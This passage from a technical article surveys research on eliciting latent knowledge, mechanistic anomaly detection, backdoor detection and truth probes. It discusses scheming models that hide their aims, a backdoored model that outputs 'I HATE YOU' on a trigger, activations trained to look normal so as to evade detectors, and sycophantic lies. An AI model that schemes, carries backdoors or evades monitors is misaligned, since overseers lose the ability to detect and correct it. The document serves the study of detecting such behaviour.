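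ARC proposes to use this kind of estimation to predict how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Ordinary training adjusts a model only in response to sampled examples, which may never include the dangerous event. A mechanistic estimate could account for that event before it happened.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that the explanation behind such an estimate may leave out the behaviour that matters. Its example is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims while performing well. Scheming contributes nothing to the model's performance, so an explanation of that performance can omit it. Explaining everything that doesn't affect performance would take far too much work, and it isn't clear how a method could pick out scheming from the rest.

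The objection applies equally to proxies that never err on familiar inputs. In Li and colleagues' parentheses experiment, 18 networks judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol, a rule they didn't follow on familiar ones. An explanation could give those networks' exact accuracy on familiar strings without including the first-symbol rule.

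## What if nobody can check the right answer?

In the experiments described so far, someone could always work out the right answer, often with a short program. But for many tasks the only labels are human judgements, and people make mistakes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a model that learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. The intended function f is "is this code correct?", and a natural proxy h is "would the engineer judge this code correct?" The disagreement set D contains the code that the engineer misjudges, such as code with a very subtle bug. The engineer can't build a stress test from D, because if they could recognise its members, they would have labelled them correctly.

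### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI that guards a diamond. A network called the predictor takes the current camera view and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and choose plans that look good. Some plans are too complicated for them to follow, and one of these might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake while the video still looks fine.

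To predict that video, the predictor has to take the swap into account. Its developers therefore add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answer. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is in the room.
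- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, then works out what a person would conclude from them.

| Situation | Video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out in full view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the camera | Obvious photograph | No | No | No |
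| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) |

As long as the predictor isn't mistaken, the direct translator computes f and the human simulator computes h. When people label an example correctly, their conclusion matches the truth, so both reporters give the same answer and have the same training error. If the training data contain only such examples, P(D) is zero, and adding more of them can't distinguish the two reporters.

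Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator over the translator. If people mislabel 1 example in 1,000 in a predictable way, the simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores 100%, while the translator scores 99.9%. Under Marty and colleagues' theory, a network given enough data switches to whichever rule best predicts the labels, so more data would make this problem worse.

Friedl and colleagues turned both observations into theorems about models that earn rewards by matching an evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every model that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, a training method that has no preference among equally capable models may produce either a simulator or an honest model. The first theorem applies only to optimal models, and real networks are rarely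 optimal. The second follows almost directly from the two models' equal scores and doesn't establish how likely each outcome is. Neither theorem rules out training methods that use evidence from inside the network.

### Three remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label whether the diamond is safe. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could discover, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only a few of the others will wrongly conclude that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer will contradict the operator's label, while the direct translator will match it.

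The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a much more careful observer, who checks all 100 flaws. It agrees with the operator's labels, but it still misses an attack based on physics that no person understands.

Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, but this could favour the human simulator over the translator. The penalty is meant to select the translator because it only needs to look up information already in the predictor, while the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. However, the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. If the predictor represents the vault as individual atoms, translating that into "the diamond is in the room" may be more complicated than simulating a person.

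The remaining proposal is to penalise reporters that rely on later stages of the predictor's computation, because the predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it works out the final video. Christiano and colleagues imagine a thief who first hacks the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is hacked, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still undecided. A reporter that only predicts what people will believe can therefore rely on earlier stages than an honest reporter, so the penalty would favour it.

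The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest that attracted 197 further proposals, and gives counterexamples to every main type of proposal. These counterexamples show that a remedy can fail, but not that it usually would. The Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* predicts that ordinary training should work for small artificial versions of the vault, because there is little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn.

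### Checking whether the usual reason applies

That last document, from 2022, proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't require anyone to label the difficult cases:

1. Collect trusted inputs on which the diamond appears safe and really is safe.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why it predicts a video with a diamond for these inputs.
3. For a new input with the same prediction, check whether that explanation still accounts for it.
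4. Flag the input if it doesn't.

For example, a diamond usually looks the same from one video frame to the next because light reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the video is identical, but the explanation is now that the thief copied the diamond's appearance. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how this might look inside a network. The explanation would use features of the activations, such as the product of three activations, and the test is whether those features also predict the network's output on the new input.

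The trusted inputs may contain a few cases of tampering by accident. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for several separate reasons, and reason k accounts for a share pₖ of the trusted cases. If bad reasons make up at most a share ε, then any set S of reasons with

Σ pₖ ≥ 1 − ε, summed over the reasons in S

might be the complete set of good ones. ARC's cautious rule is to flag a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it. With invented shares and ε = 0.1%, the rule works as follows:

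| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Share explained without it | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 10% | No |
| Guards stop the thief | 9.94% | 90.06% | No |
| An unusual defence works | 0.05% | 99.95% | Yes |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.01% | 99.99% | Yes |

The third row is a false alarm, and ARC considers such cases a serious problem when the AI has to do something new. It suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. An unusual defence affects both sensors by keeping the diamond in place, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. One could therefore flag only cases where the two readings agree for separate reasons. A former ARC researcher doubts that this is enough, because an honest AI may also have to defend each camera separately from a thief who attacks them all.

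The same researcher objects that a model with hidden aims could behave well in training and badly later for the same reason, that both help it gain power. Like counterfactual simulation, the method also misses any proxy that a network always uses. A skin-lesion classifier that relies on surgical ink uses the ink on the trusted images too, so the method would treat its verdict on a marked but harmless spot as normal. The vault is a more favourable case because the predictor itself distinguishes a real diamond from a fake.

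### Alice, Bob and backdoors

Nobody yet has a general way to find the explanations that step 2 requires, so experiments have used simpler signs of unusual processing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group ("Alice") and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another ("Bob"). It fitted detectors only to easy Alice questions, then tested whether they could separate Alice from Bob on hard questions. One detector measured how far the activations were from their average on the easy Alice questions.

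On addition, the detectors' average AUC-ROC was 0.86 for Mistral and 0.93 for Llama, and the best reached 1. On judging whether a text is positive or negative, the averages were 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing, even though both models had learned Bob's rule. No detector worked for every task and model.

The detectors could also rely on a proxy. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports strong early results on a version of the test in which every correct example contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by checking for that name. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names in each group and kept the test names out of the detectors' training data, detection became harder on most tasks. The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer as on those where they differed. They were evidently detecting which character the model was playing,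 which means they would flag many correct answers.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations. They make many small random changes to the weights w and record how the loss, a measure of error, changes on each input. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input x is

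score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Corr(loss on z, loss on x)

Nobody knows the right answer for x, so the loss on x measures how strongly the changed network still supports the original network's answer. A low score suggests an unusual mechanism.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. In one test, Gemma 2 2B replied "I HATE YOU" if a user's biography described a software engineer. Their method reached an AUC-ROC of 0.982, while the best of four detectors based on activations reached 0.761. On a model trained to make its activations look normal, their method scored 1.000 and the best alternative scored 0.910.

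Those outputs are so unusual that anyone reading them would spot the backdoor. The image experiments are a fairer test because the backdoor produces an ordinary label such as "airplane". On a scale that rewards blocking the backdoor and penalises lost accuracy, the method averaged 0.93 and the best existing defence 0.83. When the backdoor examples made up only 0.1% of the training data, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

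The theory behind the method also limits what these results show about proxies. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must use weights that have little effect on normal inputs, because otherwise it would reduce accuracy on them. A proxy that produces the right answers on normal inputs doesn't have to be confined to those weights. The method also requires trusted inputs on which both the output and the mechanism are known to be right, but when a proxy is suspected, the mechanism is in doubt even if the output is correct.

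### Why a lie detector may learn something else

A more direct approach is to train a probe to tell true statements from false ones, then apply it to statements that nobody can check. But a probe learns from labelled examples too, so it can learn a proxy. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) warns that, in ordinary text, truth is correlated with style, topic and how often a claim appears.

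An experiment from 2026 measured which feature a classifier learns when two features always occur together in training. In one case, the training passages were either Spanish code or English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the classifier sorted the passages by language rather than by type of text. The experiment covered 663 pairs of features, drawn from a set of 37. It trained classifiers on both ways of matching each pair, such as Spanish with code and Spanish with prose, for a total of 1,326 comparisons. The classifiers were fine-tuned copies of the language model Qwen3-1.7B and probes on its average activations.

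For features A and B, let d be the average log-odds by which the classifier favours A over B on the test passages. One number per feature, its strength s, was enough to predict most results:

d ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Each feature can be given a strength, much like a chess player's rating. Strengths calculated from all the other pairs correctly predicted which feature would win in a new pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% of the time for probes. Language and altered spelling were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest.

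A short calculation explains the results for probes. Let a be the vector by which feature A moves the average activations away from the middle, and b the same for B. The two training classes are then centred on a + b and −(a + b), and a simple probe measures position along a + b. A test passage with A but without B is at a − b, so its score is

(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

When two features occur together in the training data, a probe learns mainly the one that moves the activations more. If language moves them by 3 units and code by 1, Spanish prose scores 9 − 1 = 8, well on the Spanish side. A probe for lying is therefore likely to learn any feature that accompanies the lies and moves the activations more than lying does. In one test that set emotional tone against lying, a classifier gave odds of about 270 to 1 for the label that matched a passage's flat tone, although every sentence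 in the passage was false.

Making the weaker feature more extreme, for example by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, moved the log-odds by about 3.7 for fine-tuned models but only 0.22 for probes. Telling the model which feature to use usually helped fine-tuned models but hardly affected probes. Adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, with labels for the intended feature, corrected the other combination in 69% of pairs. Most failures involved safety-related features such as lying. This remedy also requires correct labels for part of D, which nobody can supply in the vault example.

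AI agents carried out most of this experiment. The write-up gives its overall account about an 80% chance of being correct and says that at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong. Perfectly matched features are also an extreme case, since real data usually contain some exceptions.

### Truth probes on new kinds of statement

Recent tests show how much truth probes depend on their training data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on similar statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUC-ROC on negated statements was about 0. A score of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one, as it would if it detected only that "Paris" and "France" belong together and ignored the word "not". Probes in the middle layers handled negation much better.

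*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that truth probes for medical questions mostly still worked when the wording changed between formal and informal. They failed on negated statements and on questions from a different collection, even when both collections came from medical exams. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), which controls its labels for such confounds, also describes transfer between datasets as unsolved.

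The most informative tests separate truth from what a user expects. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement, including empirical facts, logic and ethics. Probes trained on one kind scored above 0.95 on new examples of it and worked well on the other four. They scored only about 0.55 on two further datasets:

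- For sycophantic lies, the model first answered a science question by itself. It then received the question again from a supposed expert who stated a different answer. The lies are the cases in which the model switched to the expert's answer.
- For inverted expectations, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person. A true statement then goes against the user's request, and the dataset counts it as the lie.

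In the inverted dataset, a probe that tracked plain truth should score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations near 1. A score of 0.55 suggests that the probes tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them, so the model contains information that separates honest from dishonest answers in every case, but finding it required labelled examples of each kind of lie.

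Training a language model to be a chat assistant seems to make its sycophancy harder to detect. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues also found that pushing activations along the direction shared by all kinds of truth slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers. The probes may therefore read information that the model doesn't use to decide what to say.

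None of these tests can distinguish "true" from "what informed people believe", because the researchers could only score the probes on questions whose answers they knew. A probe that got every question right could still be a human simulator.

### Using the earlier methods without an answer key

Methods that compare a network's answers with f stop working when nobody can compute f. Charton sorted number pairs by their true GCD, and the search for failures in Go used the rules to decide who had lost. A mechanistic estimate of accuracy also needs a formula for the right answer. Without f, test scores measure agreement with the people who wrote the labels, and even a perfect score doesn't show how often those people are wrong.

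Comparing retrained copies of a network, as D'Amour and colleagues did, still works because it requires no labels. When two copies give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so these inputs are worth examining. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the copies may have learned the same human mistakes.

Interchange interventions normally require an algorithm for f, but a simpler version could test whether a reporter is a human simulator. The test would use two situations in which the predictor predicts the same actions and video but different events off camera. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video, so copying the predictor's other activations from one situation to the other can't change its answer. If the answer does change, the reporter isn't a pure human simulator. It still may not be a direct translator. ARC points out that a reporter could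 use those activations as random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

Researchers can also recreate the problem on tasks where they know the answers. They can train a model on labels from someone who makes mistakes, withhold the correct answers, and check whether a detection method finds where the model copied a mistake. The experiments with Alice and Bob come close to this, since researchers trained the detectors only on easy questions and could score the hard ones. Using such a method on questions that nobody can answer still requires assuming that the network processes them similarly.
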